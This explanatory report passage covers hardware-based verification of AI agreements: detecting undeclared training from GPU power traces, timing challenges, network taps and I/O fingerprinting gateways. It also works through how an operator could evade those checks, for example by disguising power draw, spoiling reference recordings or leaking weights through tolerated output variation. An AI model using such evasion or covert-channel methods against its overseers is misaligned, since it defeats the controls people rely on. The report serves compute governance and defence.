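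The monitor's alarm is also less specific than a classifier's, because it shows only that the GPU did something undeclared, which may not have been training a model. Calculations unrelated to AI kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time, while a classifier trained on the same GPU did not flag them. That classifier also found all 188 episodes, but it raised three false alarms during the 28.5 minutes of text generation. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which inspectors investigate but which may have an innocent explanation.

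### How false alarms add up

A monitor that checks a GPU every five seconds makes 17,280 checks a day. If it wrongly flags 1% of permitted windows, it produces about 173 false alarms a day for each GPU. Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate of 3.06% on 30-second windows would produce about 88. Inspectors couldn't investigate that many alarms from one GPU, let alone from 10,000.

Waiting for several flagged windows removes most false alarms if they occur at random. Under Kimpson's rule, an alarm needs at least three flagged windows out of five. There are 10 ways to choose three windows from five, so with a 1% false-alarm rate the chance for any given group is about

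10 × 0.01³ = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. Over 17,280 checks, that comes to about 0.17 alarms a day, or one every six days. For 10,000 GPUs, it would still be about 1,700 a day.

In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, because an unusual but permitted job can look wrong for minutes at a time. Kimpson's windows also overlap. Each starts a second after the last, so a single odd second can affect five windows in a row and trigger the alarm by itself. The calculation above is therefore too optimistic for that monitor, and long tests on permitted work are a better guide.

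A stricter rule can also miss short bursts of training, though in Kimpson's tests the monitor still found every episode when all five windows had to be above the threshold. A detector that recognises only 43% of disguised windows would miss more under such a rule. If its misses were random, it would probably still catch a long training run eventually. But a disguise that works in one window may well work in the next, in which case waiting for more windows would not help much.

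### When a reference recording fails

A monitor's reliability depends on the recordings used to build it. Kimpson tested the effect of changing both the recordings that form the profile of declared work and those that set the threshold.

| Profile | Recordings that set the threshold | Hidden episodes missed | Effect on declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation, prompts and idling | Text generation and idling | None of 188 | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
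| Text generation only | Text generation only | Unclear, since 164 began during an alarm | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Text generation only | Text generation and idling | All 188 | No alarms |

A monitor with no recordings of an idle GPU flags idling as suspicious. Its alarm hardly ever stops, which makes it useless, but inspectors would notice the failure and soon look for a gap in the recordings.

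The monitor fails without raising any alarms when idling is missing from the profile but present in the recordings used to set the threshold. Idle windows then get high scores because they don't match the profile. The threshold has to let most of them through, so it rose from 0.629 in the complete version to 0.786. Hidden training scored below 0.786 and also passed. Because there were no alarms, an inspector would think this monitor was better than the working one.

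An operator could also deliberately spoil the recordings by running training while the verifier makes them. A small amount of training is enough to raise the threshold, which is set so that at most 5% of the recorded windows exceed it. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to 340 windows of declared work, training made up about 5% of the total, and the threshold rose to the level of the training scores. The monitor then missed every window of the hidden run that most resembled declared work. If training is included in the profile, the software also treats it as normal from then on.

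A verifier can expose some silent failures by running a job it knows to be training and checking whether the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged 100% of ordinary training, while the one that had missed all 188 episodes flagged only 0.17%, so one test would have revealed the problem.

But ordinary training makes a weak test because it is easy to recognise. After Kimpson added the 18 windows of training, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed the best-hidden run completely. A useful test workload has to be about as hard to recognise as the work an operator might hide. The verifier therefore needs examples of disguised training to test the monitor, though not to build it.

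The verifier also has to make sure nothing else is running during the recordings. Kimpson compares this with inspections of nuclear warheads, where inspectors must establish that a template is genuine before they can check other warheads against it. Recordings from a single day aren't enough either. In a small test, references made from about four minutes of text generation flagged 11% of the rest of the same run but 29% of text generation on other days.

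These results come from one small model on one GPU. A company that serves dozens of models under changing loads would have to declare and record far more, and Kimpson didn't test how quickly that burden grows.

### One meter for a whole data centre

Fitting a probe to every GPU in a data centre would be a large job. A single meter on the building's supply would be simpler, but an observer would have to pick out one training run from the combined power draw of everything inside. Kimpson and colleagues tested this in a simulation where one large training run accounted for 90% of the peak computing power and eight smaller jobs ran beside it.

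A large training run doesn't repeat its steps at a constant rate. An overheating GPU or a congested network link can slow every step for minutes or hours. In the simulation, a test for one fixed frequency detected 98% of perfectly steady runs, but only 59% of runs whose frequency drifted by about 0.1 cycles a second.

The researchers therefore borrowed a method from sonar that follows a drifting tone. They divided each five-minute trace into 36 overlapping frames and measured how strongly each frequency stood out in each frame. The method then finds the path through the frames with the highest score,

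V = (sum of L − sum of J) / N

where L is how far the chosen frequency stands out in each frame, J is how many frequency steps the path moves between one frame and the next, and N is the number of frames. Suppose a tone stands out by 2 in each of three frames but moves up one step before the last. A path that stays where it was scores (2 + 2 + 0) / 3, or about 1.33, if nothing stands out there in the last frame. A path that follows the tone scores (2 + 2 + 2 − 1) / 3, or about 1.67. The method therefore follows a tone that moves slowly, while random noise seldom offers a good path.

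This method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs when the threshold was set so that 1% of traces without the large run caused a false alarm. That rate would mean about three false alarms a day for the whole building, compared with 173 a day for each GPU in the earlier example. A modest meter is enough, as long as it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second.

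Only one of eight kinds of disguise greatly weakened the method. At its strongest, it hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute traces. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. The GPUs did as much work under the disguise, but the work was less useful. In small-scale training experiments, reaching the same quality took 93% to 267% more computing. If that held for a job of one million GPU-hours, the disguised version would take between 1.93 and 3.67 million, but it is unknown whether it holds for large models.

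The simulation also omits conditions that would make detection harder. A large enough battery between the GPUs and the meter could flatten the power draw completely. Because the method detects a regular cycle, not training itself, other equipment with a similar cycle could cause a false alarm, and the method might miss training that doesn't synchronise its GPUs. The detection rates also depend on how the researchers modelled inference. The obvious next step is to test the method on recordings from a real data centre.

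### How much hidden computation a power reading can rule out

A verifier might also want to know how much computing an operator did, whatever its purpose. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much undeclared work could fit within a GPU's measured energy use. Every operation uses energy, so total energy puts some limit on total work. But the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, and a power meter can't separate these effects.

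The largest amount of hidden work that the meter can't rule out is

β = the smaller of h(r₂ − r₁)/q + B/(qF) and (1 − h)g

Here β is a fraction of the work the GPU could do at full speed in the declared number format, and h is the fraction of that capacity that the operator declares. The lowest and highest plausible energies per declared operation are r₁ and r₂, and q is the lowest energy per hidden operation. B is the uncertainty, in watts, about power not used for computing, such as idle power. F is the GPU's top speed in the declared format, and g is how many times faster the hidden work's format runs. The first expression is a limit on energy and the second is a limit on time, because hidden work can use only the part of the day that declared work leaves free.

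The researchers measured these values on an NVIDIA A100, which can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Suppose the operator declares 42% of that, or 131 trillion. At 1.10 to 2.19 trillionths of a joule each, the declared operations could draw anywhere from 144 to 287 watts. The 143-watt difference could hide undeclared work, and uncertainty about the idle power adds another 41 watts. If each hidden operation needs 0.51 trillionths of a joule, those 184 watts could power about 361 trillion hidden operations a second, or 1.16 times the GPU's 16-bit capacity. The time limit is almost the same, because the GPU has 58% of its time free and could run 8-bit operations twice as fast (0.58 × 2 = 1.16).

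A power meter alone therefore gives a very weak limit on hidden work. The limit of 1.16 is a worst case that a real operator might never reach, partly because the hidden operations that used the least energy in the experiment were multiplications by zero, which wouldn't train a useful model. If the hidden work also uses 16-bit numbers, the limit falls to 0.66. The researchers built a schedule that matched the expected energy use and hid 0.41 of the GPU's capacity, so cautious assumptions don't fully explain the weakness.

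This result is consistent with the much better results from classifiers and reference recordings, which use the shape of the power trace over time to recognise a kind of work. This calculation uses only total energy and has to allow for any kind of work.

The verifier can tighten the limit by re-running the declared work under the same conditions and measuring how much energy it should take. If this removed all doubt about the declared operations, r₂ and r₁ would be equal and the first part of the energy limit would disappear. The 41 watts of uncertainty about idle power would still allow hidden work of about 26% of capacity, so the verifier would have to reduce that uncertainty too. Kimpson and colleagues reduced the limit to 5.9% of capacity under the tightest restrictions they considered.

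These calculations assume a perfect meter, and the measured values came from the A100's own energy counter. They also assume that the declared work took place, which a power meter can't confirm. If the operator never ran it, all the energy set aside for it would be available for something else.

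## Why power, timing and network signals are stronger together

An operator can disguise a power trace by adding filler work or by spreading a job over more time. But a large training run also has to exchange data between machines and repeat its steps on a schedule. If a verifier records power, timing and network traffic separately, any false account the operator gives of the work has to fit all three.

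### What each signal limits

Power measurements limit how much computation could have run, but only loosely, because the energy per operation varies. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that energy may be the hardest trace of training to disguise. An operator can spread out the energy use or train less, but can't train the model without updating its weights.

Timing shows the rhythm of the work through the gaps between bursts of power or traffic. The verifier can also use timing to measure the speed of the hardware, by sending a GPU a task and timing the answer.

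Network records show what data moved between machines, or at least how much. They show little about a job that runs on a single server, since its data may never cross the network.

A verifier could also restrict the traffic instead of only recording it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would be difficult to classify workloads from measures such as power alone if a state were trying to cheat. They see more promise in limiting bandwidth. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but a very slow link to everything else, which is enough to send text but not gradients.

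Suppose each of those chips produces 2,000 tokens a second and each token takes 200 bytes to send. The group then needs to send about 51 megabytes a second. At that speed, 20 gigabytes of gradients would take about six and a half minutes to leave the group. An operator could still train across several groups if the groups exchanged gradients rarely enough. Scher and Thiergart list progress in such distributed training among the core difficulties of verification.

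### A worked consistency check

In an illustrative example, an operator declares that eight GPUs, each in a separate server, are training a model with 10 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the gradients take up 20 gigabytes. The GPUs combine them by ring all-reduce, a common method in which each GPU sends data only to the next one in a circle.

The software divides the gradients into eight pieces of 2.5 gigabytes. For seven rounds, each GPU passes a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values. Each GPU then holds one finished piece. Seven more rounds carry the finished pieces around the circle until every GPU has all eight. Each GPU therefore sends 14 pieces per step, or

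D = 2 × (N − 1)/N × S = 2 × 7/8 × 20 = 35 gigabytes

where N is the number of GPUs and S is the size of the gradients.

If a step takes two seconds, each GPU sends an average of 17.5 gigabytes a second, and its power draw rises and falls at 0.5 hertz (Hz), or once every two seconds. A network link of 400 gigabits a second can carry 50 gigabytes a second, so the exchange takes at least 0.7 seconds. The verifier should find a burst of traffic every two seconds, with a dip in power at the same moment. If the GPU draws 700 watts while computing and 400 while exchanging gradients, it averages

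0.65 × 700 + 0.35 × 400 = 595 watts

In an hour, each GPU completes 1,800 steps, sends 63 terabytes and uses about 0.6 kilowatt-hours.

The operator could claim that the same GPUs run eight separate copies of a chatbot, which would exchange almost no data. To hide the training, the operator could flatten the power trace by running filler work during each exchange, but this would raise average power to 700 watts and leave the traffic unchanged. It could compress the gradients to a tenth of their size, but each GPU would still send 3.5 gigabytes per step, far more than text requires. If the GPUs exchanged gradients only once every 100 steps, average traffic would fall to 1% of its old level, but a 35-gigabyte burst would still appear every 200 seconds. Compression and rare exchanges may also slow the model's learning.

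Network traffic can also distinguish jobs with similar power cycles. Kimpson and colleagues used a model of data-centre power in which the power cycle of a fine-tuning job, which adapts an already trained model, repeats 0.3 to 0.7 times a second. This range overlaps with that of large training runs, so a 0.5 Hz cycle could come from either. But if the fine-tuning job used LoRA to train only 100 million additional weights, each GPU in the example would send 0.35 gigabytes per step instead of 35.

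### What a mismatch could mean

A mismatch is a reason to investigate, since most have an innocent explanation as well as a suspicious one.

| Mismatch | What the operator might be hiding | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Normal power cycle, half the expected traffic | A second link that the tap doesn't cover | Gradients stored in one byte each instead of two |
| Normal bursts of traffic, almost flat power | Other work during the exchange | Software that overlaps the exchange with computing, or a battery in front of the meter |
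| Power and traffic both slow from 0.5 to 0.4 Hz | Extra work in every step | An overheating GPU or a congested link |
| External meter 5% above the NVML total | A small undeclared job, or false telemetry | Sensor error, fans and power-supply losses |

The expected rhythm also varies from job to job because it depends on the GPU and the size of the model, according to *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. The verifier therefore has to calculate it for each declaration. Even within a single job, the rhythm drifts by tens of percent during some faults and by 1% to 2% with daily temperature changes, according to studies that Kimpson and colleagues cite.

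An honest slowdown changes the power cycle and the traffic together. The amount of data per cycle is

D = B / f

where B is the average traffic and f is the frequency of the power cycle. If a congested link stretches each step from 2 to 2.5 seconds, traffic falls to 14 gigabytes a second and the cycle to 0.4 Hz. Dividing one by the other still gives 35 gigabytes. A verifier that checked only the traffic would raise a false alarm.

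If the operator adds half a second of hidden computing to every step, the ratio stays at 35 gigabytes, but each step uses more energy than it would with half a second of waiting. Waiting at 400 watts adds 200 joules to the usual 1,190, for a total of 1,390. Computing at 700 watts adds 350, for a total of 1,540, or about 11% more.

The verifier needs a reasonably accurate meter to use that difference. According to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), NVIDIA's documentation suggests an error of up to 5% either way for NVML's power readings. If all eight GPUs read 5% low, the unreported power adds up to 40% of one GPU's draw, so a small hidden job could pass as sensor error.

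### How the probabilities combine

Suppose a verifier has one detector for power, one for timing and one for network traffic. Each misses 20% of hidden training runs and wrongly flags 1% of permitted work. These rates are assumptions, since single detectors have missed anything from almost none to more than half of disguised training in tests. If the detectors fail independently, the chance that all three miss the same run is

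0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or 0.8%. The verifier then has to choose how many detectors must respond before it raises an alarm. Raising an alarm whenever any detector responds catches 99.2% of hidden runs, but it also flags about 3% of permitted work (1 − 0.99³). Requiring two of the three catches

3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.896

or 89.6%, and flags only about 0.03% of permitted work.

The detectors may not fail independently. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a single cause, such as a corrupted computer that processes all the readings, blinds all three at once. The chance that they all miss becomes

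0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 = 0.107

or about 10.7%, more than 13 times as high as before.

| Detectors needed for an alarm | False alarms | Hidden runs caught if failures are independent | Hidden runs caught with the 10% shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 3% | 99.2% | 89.3% |
| At least two | 0.03% | 89.6% | 80.6% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 51.2% | 46.1% |

Adding sensors barely helps with a shared failure. With ten detectors instead of three, the chance that all of them miss would still be 10%. Keeping three detectors but cutting the chance of a shared failure to 1% would reduce that chance of a complete miss to about 1.8%. The verifier therefore gains more by ensuring that no single person, program or device controls all the sensors than by buying more.

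If the operator silences one of the three sensors, the two-of-three rule is met only when both of the others respond, so the detection rate falls from 89.6% to 64%.

The choice of rule also affects how many false alarms inspectors have to handle. A verifier that checks 1,000 groups of GPUs every hour makes 24,000 checks a day. If any one detector could trigger an alarm, those checks would produce about 713 false alarms a day, compared with seven if at least two of the three detectors had to respond. Inspectors who face hundreds of false alarms a day will probably start to ignore them.

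But harmless events can also affect several detectors at once. For example, a job that crashes and restarts changes power draw, timing and network traffic. If such events trigger all three detectors in 0.5% of checks, the two-of-three rule produces about 127 false alarms a day instead of seven. One way to reduce the burden is to run an inexpensive automatic test after a first alarm and send inspectors only if the result is also suspicious.

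### What makes sensors independent

Several NVML readings count as one detector because they all pass through the operator's driver. A meter on the supply cable, a tap on the network fibre and a timed task from outside are much more independent of each other, though they may still share a clock, a locked cabinet or analysis software.

The verifier needs a common time reference to match a dip in power with a burst of traffic. In the worked example, a one-second error would place every burst in the wrong part of the step. A clock that runs fast by 20 parts per million reaches that error in about 14 hours. If all the sensors set their clocks from the operator's network, the operator can create or hide such errors.

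Separate clocks that belong to the verifier would avoid this. The verifier could correct them by running a short, known job that produces a visible pulse in every recording. Comparing frequencies and totals requires much less precision, because a clock error of 20 parts per million would change a 0.5 Hz cycle by only 0.00001 Hz.

Shared reference recordings are another weak point. If the verifier recorded its power, timing and traffic references in one session that the operator had corrupted, all three detectors could fail silently, as Kimpson's monitor did. A traffic limit calculated from the declared model's size wouldn't depend on that session.

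### Fingerprinting what leaves the building

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway for all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway hashes the contents of each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator keeps the original data. The verifier can later choose a hash and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility. The facility checks the data against the hash and re-runs the declared work, without showing the data to the verifier.

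An operator could also hide a message in details that the hash doesn't cover, such as the gaps between packets or spare fields in their headers. The gateway therefore overwrites those fields with random values and releases packets on a fixed schedule. If one side chose the random values alone, it could use them to send messages, so the operator and the verifier both contribute. Each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines them. If the operator's bits are 1011 and the verifier's are 0110, the result is 1101, with a 1 wherever they differ.

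Optical splitters divide the light in a fibre, so each side gets its own copy of the signals it needs to check. Neither side then has to trust a processor that the other supplied, which matters when rival states could each suspect a hidden flaw in the other's chips.

The largest gap is in the model's own answers. Tiny rounding differences can change the output when the facility re-runs a prompt, so the check has to tolerate some variation. An operator could use this tolerance to encode about 0.1 bits per token, by the paper's estimate. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this comes to

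200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

which is enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The estimate is a worst case, with every GPU busy and the operator in control of every answer. Making inference exactly repeatable would close most of the gap. An operator could also encode data in the timing of faked hardware failures, but only about 1,000 bits a day.

The gateway makes it hard to send out the results of hidden work but doesn't prevent the work. A company that trains a model and uses it inside the same building has little to send out. Cankaya and colleagues say that other checks on computing use have to cover this case. A power meter is an obvious candidate. The worked example would also need taps on the network between the servers, which the paper leaves to later research.

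Nobody has yet shown that the gateway works at full speed. The team's software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Engineers have built some of the parts to run at that higher speed. The design assumes that data can leave only through the gateway, so inspectors would have to look for hidden radio links and signals sent through power cables.

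### Timing a GPU's answers

A timing challenge tests the hardware directly. The verifier sends a task to the GPU, checks the answer and measures how long it took. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of challenge on an H100 and a T4, a smaller server GPU. The verifier doesn't have to trust the software on the host or the GPU, because it uses its own clock and chooses tasks that are hard to finish faster by another method.

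Three of the challenges are puzzles that keep the GPU busy:

- a search for a number whose hash falls below a target
- a long chain of calculations, each of which needs the previous result
- a search that requires multiplying large matrices on the Tensor Cores

The answers took longer when a language model ran on the same GPU. The chain competed with the model mostly for the GPU's general-purpose cores, while the matrix puzzle competed mostly for its Tensor Cores.

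The hash search depends on luck, so the standard deviation of its solving time is about equal to the average. The verifier needs to average roughly 100 searches to reduce the error to 10%. The chain's times were much steadier, so fewer trials should be enough.

The remaining challenge tests memory. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes of the H100's memory with random data and later sends a new random number at an unpredictable moment. The GPU must calculate a hash from that number and scattered parts of the stored data. If the operator has moved the data to the host's memory to make room for something else, the GPU has to fetch it over PCIe. In 550 measurements, the gap in response time between data held in GPU memory and data held in host memory exceeded 350 milliseconds. A language model with 72 billion weights did not fit beside the data, and its presence caused a visible delay.

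The memory test works well on a GPU that an operator has declared idle. It is less practical on a busy one because the test data leaves only 20 gigabytes of an 80-gigabyte card for permitted work. The puzzles need less memory, but they use more power and can slow the declared job. A slow answer also doesn't show whether the GPU is running training or inference, since either could cause the delay.

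Monfared and colleagues describe the timings as indicators, not proof. They set no formal thresholds and report no false-alarm or miss rates, so their results can't replace the assumed figures in the probability example.

An operator might forward a challenge to a different GPU. Small differences in rounding can reveal which model of GPU did the calculation, but not which individual card. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each card by its physical differences, and report up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. They want this method to replace secret keys in location checks, because someone with physical access to a card might extract its key.

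A power meter can also help detect forwarding. A puzzle that keeps a GPU busy for ten seconds should raise the GPU's power draw for ten seconds. If the right answer arrives on time but the power draw stays flat, the calculation probably ran elsewhere.

### Separate layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification. The technical layers are security features in the chips (including attestation), network taps, and analogue sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. A full version of each layer should be able to verify compliance by itself, so a cheating state would have to defeat all six. Staff can also expose attempts to tamper with the sensors, since tampering usually takes several people.

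Baker and colleagues would use the analogue sensors for compute accounting, which compares the computing that the GPUs could have done with the computing that the operator declared. One version calculates

accounted hours = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × efficiency)

where efficiency is the share of a GPU's top speed that goes into useful operations. Suppose 1,000 GPUs run for 30 days, or 720,000 GPU-hours, and each can do 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. The operator declares 1.08 × 10²⁴ operations. At 50% efficiency, that work takes 600,000 hours and leaves 120,000 unexplained. But an honest operator whose software reached only 42% efficiency would have used nearly all 720,000.

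Power and network traffic can help to distinguish inefficient software from a hidden job. Inefficient software often leaves GPUs waiting for data, which lowers their power draw, while a hidden job would keep them busy during the unexplained hours. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing power or network traffic over time with the pattern expected from the declared job. An efficient new algorithm could defeat a simple count of hours, but it might also change that pattern.

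All of these measurements can agree with a false declaration if the hidden job has the same shape as the declared one. An operator might declare one model with 10 billion weights and train another of the same size on prohibited data. Power, timing and traffic volume would look much the same. To catch this, the verifier has to re-run random parts of the declared job on computers that it trusts and compare the results. If 10% of the declared segments are false and each re-run exposes a false one, the chance that 30 random segments are all genuine is

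0.9³⁰ = 0.042

or about 4%. The operator could respond by crafting data or code that reproduces results it never computed normally, and researchers have tested defences against this only to a limited extent.

The sensors also cover only data centres the verifier knows about. To find hidden ones, Baker and colleagues propose tracing chips from the factory onwards and using intelligence work and reports from staff.

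The paper draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, not on trials of the combined system. Baker and colleagues expect that an operator could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. They also think external sensors suit agreements in which a small amount of undeclared computing is tolerable, because they leave some uncertainty about what ran.

### The cost of watching every link

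Precise accounting might require a sensor for every GPU. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone, so full coverage would take millions of sensors. One meter per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

Taps on the links between individual GPUs would be harder to build because these links carry terabytes a second, and some of the hardware is proprietary or shares a package with the chip. Taps between servers are more practical because those links carry closer to 100 gigabytes a second, though one tap would still fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds.

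The verifier needs only byte counts for the consistency check, even when the traffic is encrypted. In the worked example, recording the number of bytes one GPU sends in each millisecond would take about 0.7 gigabytes a day, assuming eight bytes per count. Keeping a random 1% of the GPU's outgoing data would take about 15 terabytes a day. Checking what the data contained would still require samples and the keys to decrypt them.

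### Sensors that leak secrets

A verifier's sensor can itself become a side channel. A network tap that stores unencrypted traffic may capture users' prompts, gradients or weights. A fast power probe might reveal a model's architecture in the same way an attacker's probe would. An operator therefore has good reason to refuse sensors that send raw recordings to a rival company or state.

Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides inspect simple, open designs, check a random sample of the devices and keep them off the internet. Inspectors could examine the recordings on site under the operator's supervision, as nuclear inspectors do. These precautions also reduce the risk that a sensor contains a hidden means of sabotage.

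Sending out conclusions instead of recordings would reduce the leak further. A current probe that takes 200,000 two-byte readings a second produces about 35 gigabytes a day. A sealed computer on the site could analyse the readings and report only match or mismatch once an hour, which is 24 bits a day. But the verifier would then depend on that computer, and if it processed the signals from all three sensors, a fault in it would be a shared failure like the one in the probability example. Using a separate computer for each signal would cost more but keep the signals independent.

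A slower sensor is another option. In simulation, two readings a second were enough to find the rhythm of training. That rate can't show individual layers, but it might still reveal when the operator trains and how large its jobs are.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have measured power, timing and network traffic together on a real cluster and tested whether the combination exposes hidden training. Rahman and Tajdari combined power with PCIe traffic, but they took both readings from NVML, so the two weren't independent. Kimpson measured the supply current of one GPU. The facility-wide results come from simulated power. The underlying model of training resembles public traces, but its developers had no proprietary data for a direct comparison. Monfared and colleagues timed individual GPUs. The network gateway is still a design.

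The case for combining the signals therefore rests on physical reasoning and on an assumption about how independently the detectors fail. A fairly small experiment could test that assumption with several servers that exchange gradients, separately controlled sensors, a realistic mix of permitted work and a team that tries to defeat all the sensors at once. If each detector missed 20% of 1,000 hidden runs and the failures were independent, about eight runs would escape all three. With the 10% shared failure from the probability example, about 107 would.
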